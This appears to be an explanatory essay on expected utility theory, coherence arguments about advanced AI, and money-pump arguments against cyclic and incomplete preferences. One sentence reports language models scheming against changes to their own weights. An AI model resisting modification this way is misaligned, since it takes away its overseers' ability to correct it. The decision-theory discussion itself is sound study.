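# Whether real agents have utility functions, and what money-pump arguments show

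## What the utility theorem says, and the claim built on it

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent wants more. Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under risk in economics and decision theory. It describes an agent that multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet four conditions will choose as though it did this calculation. Their theorem became part of the foundations of microeconomics.

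Since about 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence have expected sufficiently capable machines to end up choosing in this way, whatever their designers intended. They reason that an agent that chooses otherwise can be exploited through a series of offers, each of which it would accept, that together leave it worse off by its own standards. Critics answer that exploitation is not part of the theorem, and that real minds may never reach the state it describes. Much of this disagreement is about what the theorem assumes and what people have added to it.

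### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, which decision theorists write as 0.7A + 0.3B. If A is a car and B is a bicycle, this lottery gives you one or the other, not both. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery with probability 1. A lottery whose prizes are lotteries also counts, because multiplying the probabilities reduces it to a single lottery over outcomes.

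X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X, and is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y) when both hold. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are four conditions on the relation ≿.

- Completeness: for all lotteries X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
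- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for any lottery Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and nothing to a coin flip between coffee and nothing.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. A small enough risk of the worst outcome is worth taking for the best one, and a large enough risk is not.

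Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, states continuity in a form that is easier to calculate with. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there is a probability r at which the agent is indifferent between Y and rX + (1−r)Z. The two versions are equivalent given the other three axioms.

Whether the completeness axiom is a substantive assumption depends on what a preference is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, the axiom holds automatically, because an agent that faces two options must end up with one of them. If a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, an agent could easily lack a judgement in either direction and still pick something.

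Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. Suppose the relation ≿ satisfies the four axioms. Then there is a function u, which gives each outcome ω a number u(ω), such that for all lotteries L and M

L ≿ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

Here L(ω) is the probability of outcome ω under L, and each sum, taken over all outcomes, is the expected utility of a lottery. The function u is unique up to a positive linear change of scale, which means it can be replaced by any function of the form au + b with a > 0, and by no other.

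Conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because expected utilities are real numbers, which can always be ranked. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the gap between their expected utilities but cannot reverse it, and a small enough change in the probabilities cannot overturn a strict preference. So if any axiom fails, no utility function over these outcomes fits the agent's preferences. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent, and an agent with coherent preferences is called representable, meaning that it behaves as if it were maximising some utility function.

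Utility is different from money. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected monetary value of 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3, but a coherent agent may still turn it down if losing £4 would matter enough to the agent.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C, and that it is indifferent between B for certain and the lottery 0.7A + 0.3C. The scale is free, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Indifference means equal expected utility, and therefore

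u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The agent now faces a new choice, between 0.5B + 0.5C and 0.4A + 0.6C. The expected utilities are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so a coherent agent will take the 40% chance of A.

We can also reach this answer without utilities, which shows where the axioms are used. Independence allows the agent to swap B for the lottery it likes equally well, which turns 0.5B + 0.5C into 0.5(0.7A + 0.3C) + 0.5C, or 0.35A + 0.65C. Both options are now gambles between A and C, and a 40% chance of the better prize, A, is preferable to a 35% chance. The general proof is similar. It sets the utilities of the best and worst outcomes at 1 and 0, uses continuity to find the gamble between those two that the agent likes exactly as much as each outcome in between, and uses independence to substitute these gambles for the outcomes.

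The particular numbers are largely arbitrary. Under the rescaled function 10u + 5, the three outcomes get 15, 12 and 5, the two lotteries get 8.5 and 9, and the prediction is the same. Squaring the original utilities also keeps A above B above C, but it puts B at 0.49, so an agent with that function would strictly prefer the 70% gamble to B, contradicting the indifference at the start. The agent's preferences do fix B's utility at seven tenths of the way from C's to A's. If the agent instead strictly prefers 0.5B + 0.5C, no assignment of numbers to A, B and C will fit its preferences. Either it violates an axiom or its preferences changed between the questions.

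### Computing a utility function, or only behaving as if

The agent in the example doesn't have to contain the number 0.7. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A $100,000 dialysis machine saves three lives, a $1 million liver transplant saves one, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses saves an expected hundred. If no reallocation of the money would save more people, Robert chooses as if he had a fixed price for a life, leaving aside options too large for the budget. He may never have thought of such a price, and may find the idea repugnant. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, and no option falls in between, then prices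 of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

Most versions of the argument about AI need only this "as if" reading, since an outside observer can predict an agent's choices without knowing how it makes them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who seems to have been the first to make the argument, made a stronger claim. In a November talk, Omohundro (2007) argued that a self-improving machine will choose to write down an explicit utility function, because doing so takes few resources and rules out circular preferences. This is a prediction about the machine's internal design, and it could be false even if the machine's behaviour were perfectly coherent.

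### Three claims that need separate support

People invoke the theorem on behalf of three quite different claims, and often slide from one to another.

Some philosophers hold that rationality requires coherence. On this view, a person who violates an axiom is making a mistake, much like a person who holds contradictory beliefs, and it would still be a mistake if everybody made it.

Whether real agents have utility functions is a separate, empirical question. The evidence has long suggested that humans do not. Decades ago, experiments on choices between gambles found that people systematically violate the independence axiom, and Yudkowsky calls the finding that people are not expected utility maximisers "a very tame idea nowadays".

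The claim about AI is a prediction that agents will tend to become representable by a utility function as they become more capable. Someone can accept this prediction while rejecting the claim about present-day agents. Omohundro, for example, thought that the theory describes humans rather badly but would describe advanced AI extremely well. Even if rationality requires agents to be representable in this way, the prediction could be false, because a capable agent might have no reason to meet a standard that philosophers have set for it.

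The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the four axioms. Someone still has to argue that agents should satisfy them, do satisfy them, or will. Whether they will has become a practical question since language models began occasionally scheming against changes to their own weights. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* discusses whether almost any mind would converge on this behavior once it was smart enough, or whether the models are imitating what people have written about them.

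### The coherence argument

*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. The reasoning is easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever improving its position by its own standards. Competitors have an incentive to find such weaknesses and take the agent's money. Markets therefore push agents towards rational behaviour, and natural selection does something similar to species.

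But both pressures act only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. Omohundro uses this to explain why evolution has left humans only partly rational: we do well in situations that our ancestors often met, and badly in new ones. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for every vulnerability it might ever have and remove them all before anyone exploits them, if that doesn't take too many resources. The limit of this process is an agent that maximises expected utility.

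The proviso about expense is important. Levine gives a recent, more cautious version of the claim, in which competition "may" over time select for agents that are well modelled as maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. He says a serious drawback of this whole picture is that it assumes unlimited computing power. Updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation, and the number of possible histories an agent would have to maximise over grows exponentially.

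Yudkowsky's argument relies on dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated when some available alternative is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. In his example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade, provided that she likes apples at all. She gave four apples for each orange she acquired, but received only two apples for the first orange she gave up and three for the second. Yudkowsky's general thesis is that whenever no consistent set of relative values fits an agent's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would have left it with more of something and less of nothing.

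His conclusion is in one respect weaker than Omohundro's. He grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but argues that a machine much cleverer than we are will look coherent to us, because we will not be able to spot the remaining places where it defeats its own purposes. This is a claim about how humans should model the machine. It could hold even if the machine were thoroughly incoherent in ways that only a still cleverer observer could detect.

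The philosopher Adam Bales divides the coherence argument into three premises, which makes it much easier to see which premise each objection targets. The first, exploitability, is that an agent that violates any of the axioms can be offered a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. The second, avoidance, is that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way, because designers and AI systems themselves will work to make AI competent, market selection will favour competent AI, and exploitability gets in the way of competence. Together with the theorem, these two premises imply that advanced AI will behave as if maximising expected utility. The third, informativeness, is that knowing this would help anyone predict what the AI will do. Without this premise, the conclusion could still be true but would be of little use.

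Bales rejects all three. He finds no argument in the literature that an agent which violates continuity faces a guaranteed loss. He doubts that complete immunity to exploitation is worth what an agent must give up for it. He also points out that, with enough freedom in describing the outcomes, any behaviour fits some utility function. He still thinks the argument may give some reason to expect AI to be pushed towards coherence, particularly where exploitation is a real risk.

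### What the theorem leaves out

In the 2007 and 2008 talks, Omohundro said that the expected utility theorem itself shows that an agent must behave like a maximiser or else be vulnerable. *AI prediction case study 5* later repeated this attribution without questioning it, although it critically examines his argument and disputes many of his assumptions.

The VNM theorem shows that preferences satisfying four axioms can be represented by a utility function. It makes no reference to exploitation or dominated strategies, so it is a mistake, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley has pointed out, to treat it as proof that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited. That conclusion needs a further argument for each axiom, usually a money-pump argument. A money-pump argument describes a series of offers, each acceptable to an agent that violates the axiom, that together leave the agent worse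 off by its own preferences. Such arguments also depend on assumptions about what the agent foresees and how it plans. Thornley thinks the money-pump arguments for the completeness axiom fail, because an agent can protect itself by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

Omohundro tried to supply the missing step in a 2007 paper, which aimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities without assuming the axioms. Thornley argues that the derivation overlooks completeness and therefore confuses transitivity with a lack of cycles. An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. For example, it might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but strictly prefer A to C. Because these preferences are intransitive, no utility function represents them.

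Thornley concluded that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems that an agent is either representable as an expected utility maximiser or liable to pursue dominated strategies. One critic answered with a small theorem about an agent that has a price for switching from one situation to the other in every pair, and that never loses money overall on a round trip. If this agent would pay to move from one situation to a second, and pay again to move from the second to a third, it must demand payment to return to the first, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. This is a real theorem that starts from the absence of money pumps, but it also assumes a price for every pair, which amounts to completeness. It rules out only a certain kind of cycle and does not involve probabilities.

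So the two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which results should be called coherence theorems. The term has always been used loosely. Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* applies it both to results showing that an agent without a consistent ordering must be executing dominated strategies and to results showing that beliefs or decisions with certain properties map onto a certain mathematical structure. The VNM theorem is of the second kind, but the coherence argument needs the first. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

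### Savage, Dutch books and the complete class theorem

People cite other results besides the VNM theorem, and John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks VNM is the wrong one to rely on. In the VNM setting, the probabilities are given as part of the lotteries: the agent is told that A has a 70% chance, and the axioms govern how it responds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* likewise notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, whereas Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey treated them as an agent's degrees of belief. Outside a casino, hardly any choice comes with known chances. A theorem that starts from known chances also cannot explain why an agent should reason with probabilities at all, which is what Wentworth wants explained.

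Savage's theorem partly answers him. It derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, so the probabilities don't have to be given in advance. Its logical form, however, is similar to that of the VNM theorem. If preferences satisfy a list of axioms, including completeness, they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. As with the VNM theorem, neither the axioms nor the conclusion involves exploitation.

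Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money however things turn out. An agent is open to one if and only if its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. This person would trade one apple for a deal that returns 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, because by their own reckoning the deal is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They are certain to lose a fifth of an apple. This is a good reason to keep one's degrees of belief consistent with the laws of probability, but it places no constraint on preferences, so it cannot establish that an agent has a utility function.

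The remaining argument is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. Yudkowsky takes it to be the real argument, though he admits he cannot demonstrate it simply. The theorem concerns policies, which are rules for what to do given what one observes. Roughly, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to all the circumstances the agent might be in.

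Suppose, for example, that one policy scores 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and a second does the reverse. A third policy that scores 4 in either case is dominated, because flipping a coin to choose between the first two gives an average of 5 whatever the weather. It is also not the best policy at any probability of rain, because one of the first two always has an expected score of at least 5. If the third policy scored 6 instead, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for an agent that gives rain a probability of one half.

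The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, and it derives probabilities without assuming them. But the toy case starts with a number for how well each policy does in each kind of weather, and an agent for which such numbers exist can already compare all the results. Thornley objects more generally that the theorem presupposes complete and transitive preferences, so it doesn't apply to an agent without them.

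One reply to Wentworth's complaint about probabilities is that the VNM approach needs only some source of known chances, such as a well-tested coin. If an agent is indifferent between a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, and a ticket that yields A if it rains and B if it does not, its indifference shows that it treats rain as 60% likely. Wentworth accepts that this works where an agent's forecasting is separate from its choosing, but doubts that every agent separates the two so neatly.

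Even if he is right about that, changing theorems does not remove the main gap, because Savage's theorem and Wald's both assume an agent that can already compare everything it might get. Wentworth thinks the "real" coherence theorem has yet to be discovered, and he is persuaded by the number of partial ones that seem to support the same conclusion, rather than by any single result.

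## Exploiting an agent whose preferences run in a circle

The best-known money pump targets an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A person can arrive at such preferences without any obvious mistake. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines someone choosing between cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. This person can't taste a difference of one lump, and prefers less sugar when the cups taste the same. They can taste a difference of two lumps, and then they prefer the sweeter cup. So they prefer one lump (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one.

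### The standard pump, with and without foresight

Suppose the coffee drinker has a one-lump cup and 10 units of money, and would pay one unit to swap their cup for one they prefer, however much they have already spent. A trader offers three lumps in exchange for the one-lump cup and one unit, and the drinker accepts. The trader then offers two lumps in place of three, and then one lump in place of two, each for one more unit. The drinker accepts both offers and is back with a one-lump cup but only 7 units of money, and the trader can repeat the same three trades.

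This drinker treats every offer as if it were the last. That weakens the argument, because a trader who knows more than the customer can take money from anybody, whatever their preferences. To show that the cyclic preferences cause the loss, we have to assume that the agent knows the whole series of offers from the start. Such an agent can use foresight, which means predicting its own later choices and taking them into account now.

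Such an agent will normally accept the first trade and refuse the second, although people often say it would refuse the first. At the third offer, the drinker would trade two lumps with 8 units for one lump with 7. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to one lump with 7 units, while refusing it leaves three lumps with 9. The drinker prefers three lumps to one, and more money to less, so they refuse. That makes the first offer a choice between one lump with 10 units and three lumps with 9, and the drinker accepts. They have paid one unit for a cup they like better, as in any ordinary purchase.

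In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz notes that the agent refuses at once only if it prefers one lump with 7 units to three lumps with 9. The pump fails whether or not it does. He also shows that the pump fails for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as each refusal ends the dealings. An agent that correctly foresees where a trade will lead accepts it only if it prefers that result to what it already has.

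### Pumps that work despite foresight

Rabinowicz then found a way to exploit the agent anyway. His persistent trader repeats any refused offer at the next stage, and there are three stages in all. At the last stage the agent will accept whatever swap is on offer, since nothing comes after it. Knowing this, they will also accept at the second stage. At the first stage they therefore choose between making three trades, which leads to one lump with 7 units, and making two, which leads to two lumps with 8. They prefer the first result, so they make all three trades, although they could have kept the same cup and all their money by refusing every time.

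A weakness of this reasoning is that it assumes the agent would keep choosing rationally, and keep expecting to, even after making an irrational choice. Suppose the drinker expects that after accepting the first offer they would choose erratically and end up with three lumps, but that after refusing it they would end up with two. Then refusing is rational. The drinker can make this prediction and still be perfectly rational so far, because the erratic choices would come only after an irrational one. To rule the prediction out, we would have to require rational agents to keep trusting themselves after seeing themselves choose irrationally, which seems too much to ask.

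Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a different series of offers, which they call the Upfront Money Pump. The agent starts with A and knows all the offers in advance. Accepting any offer ends the dealings.

1. The agent may pay one unit and keep A. If it refuses, it gets the second offer.
2. It may swap A for B, free of charge. If it refuses, it gets the third offer.
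3. It may swap A for C, free of charge. If it refuses, it keeps A and all its money.

The decision tree for this has a single trunk with a branch at each offer. The branches end in A minus one unit, B, and C, and the trunk ends in A.

The agent reasons backward from the last offer. It prefers C to A, so it would accept the third offer and swap. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C, and since the agent prefers B to C, it would accept B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. The agent prefers A minus one unit to B, so it pays. The coffee drinker hands over one unit and keeps the one-lump cup, although refusing all three offers would have left them with both the cup and the unit. They pay because they correctly foresee that they would otherwise swap the cup away.

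The argument needs much less self-trust here, because every choice that foresight recommends ends the dealings. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The agent would then reach the second offer still rational and still confident that it is. If refusing there were rational too, it would go on to take C at the third offer. But it could have had B, which it prefers to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational, and the agent would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore get it B when it could have had A minus one unit, which it prefers to B. So refusing the first offer is not rational either. This reasoning does not depend on any assumption about what the agent would do after an irrational choice.

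The loss can also be large. Suppose the agent's preferences stay circular even when each preferred option costs one cent more than the alternative, however high the prices. The trader then draws up a schedule that ends with C for one cent, preceded by B for two cents, A for three, C for four, and so on back to a first offer of A for $1,000,000.02. The schedule contains about a hundred million offers, but the trader has to make only the first. The agent prefers each offer to the next, so it accepts the first and pays over a million dollars for what it already had.

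### What the upfront pump assumes

Gustafsson is unusually careful to set out what his argument depends on. In plainer words than his, it needs the following.

- Knowledge and stability: the agent knows the whole decision problem in advance, and its preferences stay the same throughout.
- Limited foresight: wherever the agent can arrive without having chosen irrationally, it chooses rationally and trusts itself to do so at other such points.
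- Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Someone who sticks to a plan because they made it earlier violates this.
- Room to pay: if the agent prefers X to Y, there is some loss small enough that it would still prefer X with the loss to Y without it.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free by walking away from all the trader's offers.
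- Possibility: the series of offers could occur, with every plan open to the agent. It doesn't have to be likely.
- No luck in rationality: if some combination of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation.

The agent might also avoid exploitation by distinguishing outcomes more finely. It might say that it prefers A minus one unit to B in general, but prefers B to "A minus one unit when I could have kept A for nothing". It would then refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that if agents may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, no pattern of choice could violate a requirement of rationality. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only when rationality permits an agent to care about the difference, and he argues that it does not permit caring about this one.

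If we grant all of this, it follows that rational preferences contain no cycles. This conclusion is weaker than the transitivity axiom, and Gustafsson needs further pumps to argue for transitivity and the other axioms.

Arif Ahmed has defended cyclic agents with a rule he calls self-regulation. Roughly, the agent avoids any option that might lead to a result it would never pick from the full menu, if it has an alternative that does not. Nobody offered A, B, C and A minus one unit all together would pick the last, so a self-regulating agent refuses the first offer and keeps its money. Gustafsson objects that the argument by contradiction still applies, so refusing is still irrational. Ahmed answers that, irrational or not, the agent does not get exploited. That is irrelevant to Gustafsson's question of what rationality requires, but it is nearly all that matters for predicting whether capable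 machines will lose their cyclic preferences.

But Gustafsson also has a pump for these agents. The agent holds a ticket that gives it A, B or C with equal probability. After the draw, the trader will offer to swap the option it drew for one it prefers, for two units: C for A, A for B, or B for C. The agent will accept in every case, so it can expect an equal chance of A, B and C, less two units. Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel the later trade for one unit. The agent pays, because losing one unit is better than losing two. Self-regulation can't rule out this payment, because the agent would choose neither result from the full menu, where keeping the ticket without paying is better than both.

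### What the loss shows

The most straightforward reading of the money-pump argument is that an agent with cyclic preferences may lose money. If the danger is practical, practical remedies should be enough. The agent can refuse to deal with strangers who offer suspiciously convenient swaps. If it has already completed the cycle once, it can notice that it is three units poorer and stop trading.

On this reading, an agent's reason to be coherent also depends on who is around, so of two agents with the same preferences, only one might have a reason to change them. To exploit the cycle, a trader has to know about it, be able to supply A, B and C, and want something the agent has. An agent that never meets such a trader loses nothing, and an agent powerful enough to control its surroundings could make sure it never meets one. The size of the loss matters too. If an agent loses one unit a year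 to a cycle, it may lose less by living with it than by searching through all its preferences for others like it. The practical reading therefore supports a prediction only about agents in environments where cycles lead to losses that are frequent and large enough to matter.

The blog post *a confusion about preference orderings* takes this dependence further. It points out that an agent that goes from A round to A again is worse off only if it loses something it values along the way and can't get it back. People take it for granted that the loss can't be undone because nobody can create money from nothing, but that is a fact about the world, not about the agent's preferences. The post also argues that an agent able to plan could notice this fact and avoid the pump, so the problem lies in assuming that the agent can't plan. That is true of the standard pump, but in the upfront pump, planning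 leads the agent to pay.

The other reading comes from the philosopher David Lewis's remark about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. In *Why conditionalize?*, he observed that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that anyone who sees one coming can decline to do business. For him, the point of the argument is that a person open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not it is risky. Yudkowsky's bettor, whose chances for heads and tails added up to more than 100%, fits this description well. The trader only revealed the contradiction between the value the bettor put on the deal by adding up its parts and the smaller amount the bettor could see it would return however the coin landed.

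Yair Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, applies Lewis's remark to money pumps, where the contradiction is harder to find. The three preferences in a cycle concern three different pairs, so the agent never gives two verdicts on the same pair. The nearest thing to a contradiction is that the agent would pay to go from A to C directly, but would want compensation for each step of the route through B. This is contradictory only if going from A to C must have the same value by every route, which means that each option has a value of its own that doesn't depend on what the agent compares it with. Anyone who accepts that assumption already has grounds to reject cyclic preferences without the money pump.

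Gustafsson once tried to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences without using trades. If the agent is offered all three options at once, it will prefer another option to whichever one it takes. Levy replies that this assumes preferences between pairs carry over to a choice among three. He uses a case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, and he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home when he could be climbing would be cowardly. Yet he prefers staying at home to Rome. Offered all three, he can happily go to Rome. Gustafsson removes the cycle by treating a cowardly stay at home and an innocent one as different outcomes. But Levy's objection also covers agents whose options can't be redescribed in this way, because they too could choose among three without consulting their preferences between pairs, even at random.

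Rabinowicz has a more direct reason for doubting that exploitability proves irrationality. You might have strong evidence for a claim but good grounds to expect that someone will brainwash you into doubting it next week. It would be sensible not to defer today to the opinion you will hold then. Yet a bookmaker who offers you one set of bets now and another next week can guarantee that you lose money overall, even though your opinions are well founded. Rabinowicz thinks cyclic preferences might also be well founded when the options differ in several respects. For example, three boxes of Christmas ornaments might each contain a red, a blue and a green ball. Within each colour you can tell only the best shade from the worst, and each pair of boxes differs noticeably in just one colour. If you always prefer the box that is noticeably better in some colour and noticeably worse in none, your preferences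 can run in a circle.

So the second reading needs the premise that rational preferences never expose their owner to this kind of loss, even in situations that will never arise. Gustafsson's assumptions above about unexploitability and luck supply it. These assumptions about rationality may well be true, but solving the decision tree does not support them. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deliberately leave open whether vulnerability to the pump shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

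### A cycle with no trader

Demski thinks part of the trouble is the usual story, which seems to require a genie who can replace one state of the world with another for a fee. No such genie exists. He proposes to read preferences as describing what happens while an agent is making up its mind. The agent starts with a default option, A. It thinks of C, prefers it, and makes it the new default. Then it thinks of B and switches again. Then it notices that it prefers A to B and returns to A, having lost thinking time instead of money. The agent would do better to treat A, B and C as equally good and look for an option D that is better than all three.

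Unlike the argument that relies on a trader, this one applies to any agent that deliberates, however isolated or powerful, because any such agent can waste time in this way. It also covers preferences about things that nobody could hand over in a trade, such as whether some abstract statement is true.

This is still a practical argument, however, in which the agent loses time instead of losing money to a trader, and the remedies are still easy. An agent could record the options it has considered and pick one at random when it returns to the first. It would lose only the time spent going round the cycle once, and could keep its cyclic preferences for choices between two options. Rabinowicz distinguishes vicious cycles, where the agent has no rational way to choose from the whole set, from benign ones, where it has. Only agents with vicious cycles seem to get stuck in Demski's loop, whereas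 the persistent trader, who offers just one swap at a time, can exploit agents with either kind. Demski grants that his reading restricts how an agent can think, perhaps unnecessarily. An agent that never compares options one at a time against a default would not get stuck in this loop.

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, doubts that going round in a circle need be bad. Someone might eat a superb meal when hungry, feel full, and then gladly pay to become hungry again so as to enjoy another, perhaps paying for the meals too. By the usual test they are a money pump, but in their own view they are buying a service they value, because they enjoy the change from one state to the other. We could keep the utility function by assigning numbers to changes instead of states, but Tyre points out that an agent might equally like to rotate between different changes. And if we are no longer persuaded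 by Dutch books that circling is bad, it is unclear why we should want to keep the function.

Demski answers that the diner is not stuck in the kind of loop he means. The diner wants to eat the meal before getting hungry again, and would gain nothing from merely thinking about it. Demski contrasts the diner with people who go from one relationship to the next, each time feeling they are moving towards something better, but who would never endorse the whole series. The diner does endorse the whole series, so it is hard to see what they have lost.

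The two kinds of case differ in whether the person gets anything for their money. A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* describes someone who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and who pays a dollar to swap every Saturday and every Monday. This person is not a money pump, because each payment buys the shirt they prefer for the days ahead. Now suppose that, for next Monday alone, they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They hold a ticket for a red shirt on that day. They swap it for a yellow ticket, swap that for a green one, and pay a dollar to get the red one back. They have lost a dollar and hold the ticket they started with, without having worn any of the shirts. To exploit Tyre's diner in the same way, a trader would need to find a cycle in the diner's preferences for one particular evening, and a person who enjoys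 getting hungry again between meals may not have one.

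## Agents that cannot compare some options

An agent can avoid cyclic preferences and still be unable to compare many of its options. Avoiding cycles is therefore not enough to give it a utility function, because the completeness axiom also requires it to compare any two lotteries. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. Unless there is also a good money pump for completeness, those arguments don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

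### Gaps and indifference

Suppose you can have a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither to the other. Adding a dollar to the egg may well not change that. If you were indifferent, the dollar would make you prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten one-dollar bills would make you prefer that pot. Thornley, who gives the egg and album example, uses the term "preferential gap" for a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to either option. Preferences with at least one such gap are incomplete.

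An agent has a gap between X and Y (X ∥ Y) when neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X holds, and is indifferent when both hold. Gustafsson points out that these definitions alone make no practical difference. If we relabelled all of a coherent agent's indifference as gaps, it could go on making the same choices and would be no easier to exploit. The distinction matters in practice because adding a dollar to one option breaks indifference but can leave a gap in place. A larger improvement, such as adding a hundred thousand dollars to the egg, might well close the gap.

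No utility function represents such preferences. In an example from *Why Not Subagents?*, someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both of the others, and pepperoni could not come out ahead of mushroom. (Such preferences can come from a committee whose members must all agree, although its members might then strike deals that fill the gaps.)

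Preferences can also have gaps when the options involve risk. Suppose someone likes tea best, then cocoa, then coffee, and must choose between a cup of cocoa and a lottery that yields either tea or coffee. They might prefer the lottery when tea is more than 80% likely, prefer the cocoa when tea is less than 60% likely, and have no preference in between. If we set u(tea) = 1 and u(coffee) = 0, any utility for cocoa between 0.6 and 0.8 agrees with all their preferences but also adds some that they lack. The whole range describes their preferences better than any one number. They prefer one option to another when it has higher expected utility for every value in the range.

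Having to choose between two options doesn't give an agent complete preferences, though people often say it does. A single choice is consistent with the agent preferring what it took, being indifferent, or having a gap in its preferences and picking arbitrarily. We can distinguish these cases by observing several choices. If an agent sometimes swaps the egg for the album and sometimes swaps the album for the egg, it strictly prefers neither. If it also sometimes turns down the egg plus a dollar in favour of the album, it isn't indifferent either.

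This test can give false positives. The coffee drinker in the previous section couldn't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. Similarly, someone might be indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar, yet prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Their preferences would be complete but intransitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly which rationality conditions the test needs to reveal incompleteness. They add that the test need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably does so only if the preferences are complete.

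### The pump for completeness

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps, and Gustafsson discusses it as the Single-Souring Money Pump. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and between A− and B. It starts with A and knows in advance that it will get the following two offers.

1. It may swap A for B. If it refuses, it keeps A and the dealings end.
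2. If it accepted the first offer, it may now swap B for A−. If it refuses, it keeps B.

At the second offer, the agent has no preference between A− and B, so it may swap or not. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and ending up with either B or A−. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. If it accepts both offers, it has paid a dollar to end up with the egg it started with.

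The agent can turn down either offer without going against any of its preferences, and either refusal prevents the loss. In the upfront pump against cyclic preferences, by contrast, the agent preferred paying to everything it expected to get by refusing. An agent with gaps that tossed a fair coin at each offer would still lose the dollar a quarter of the time, and a trader who could repeat the offers every day would profit from this. The agent therefore has a reason not to settle each choice by a fresh coin toss, but it can choose more carefully within the gaps without getting rid of them.

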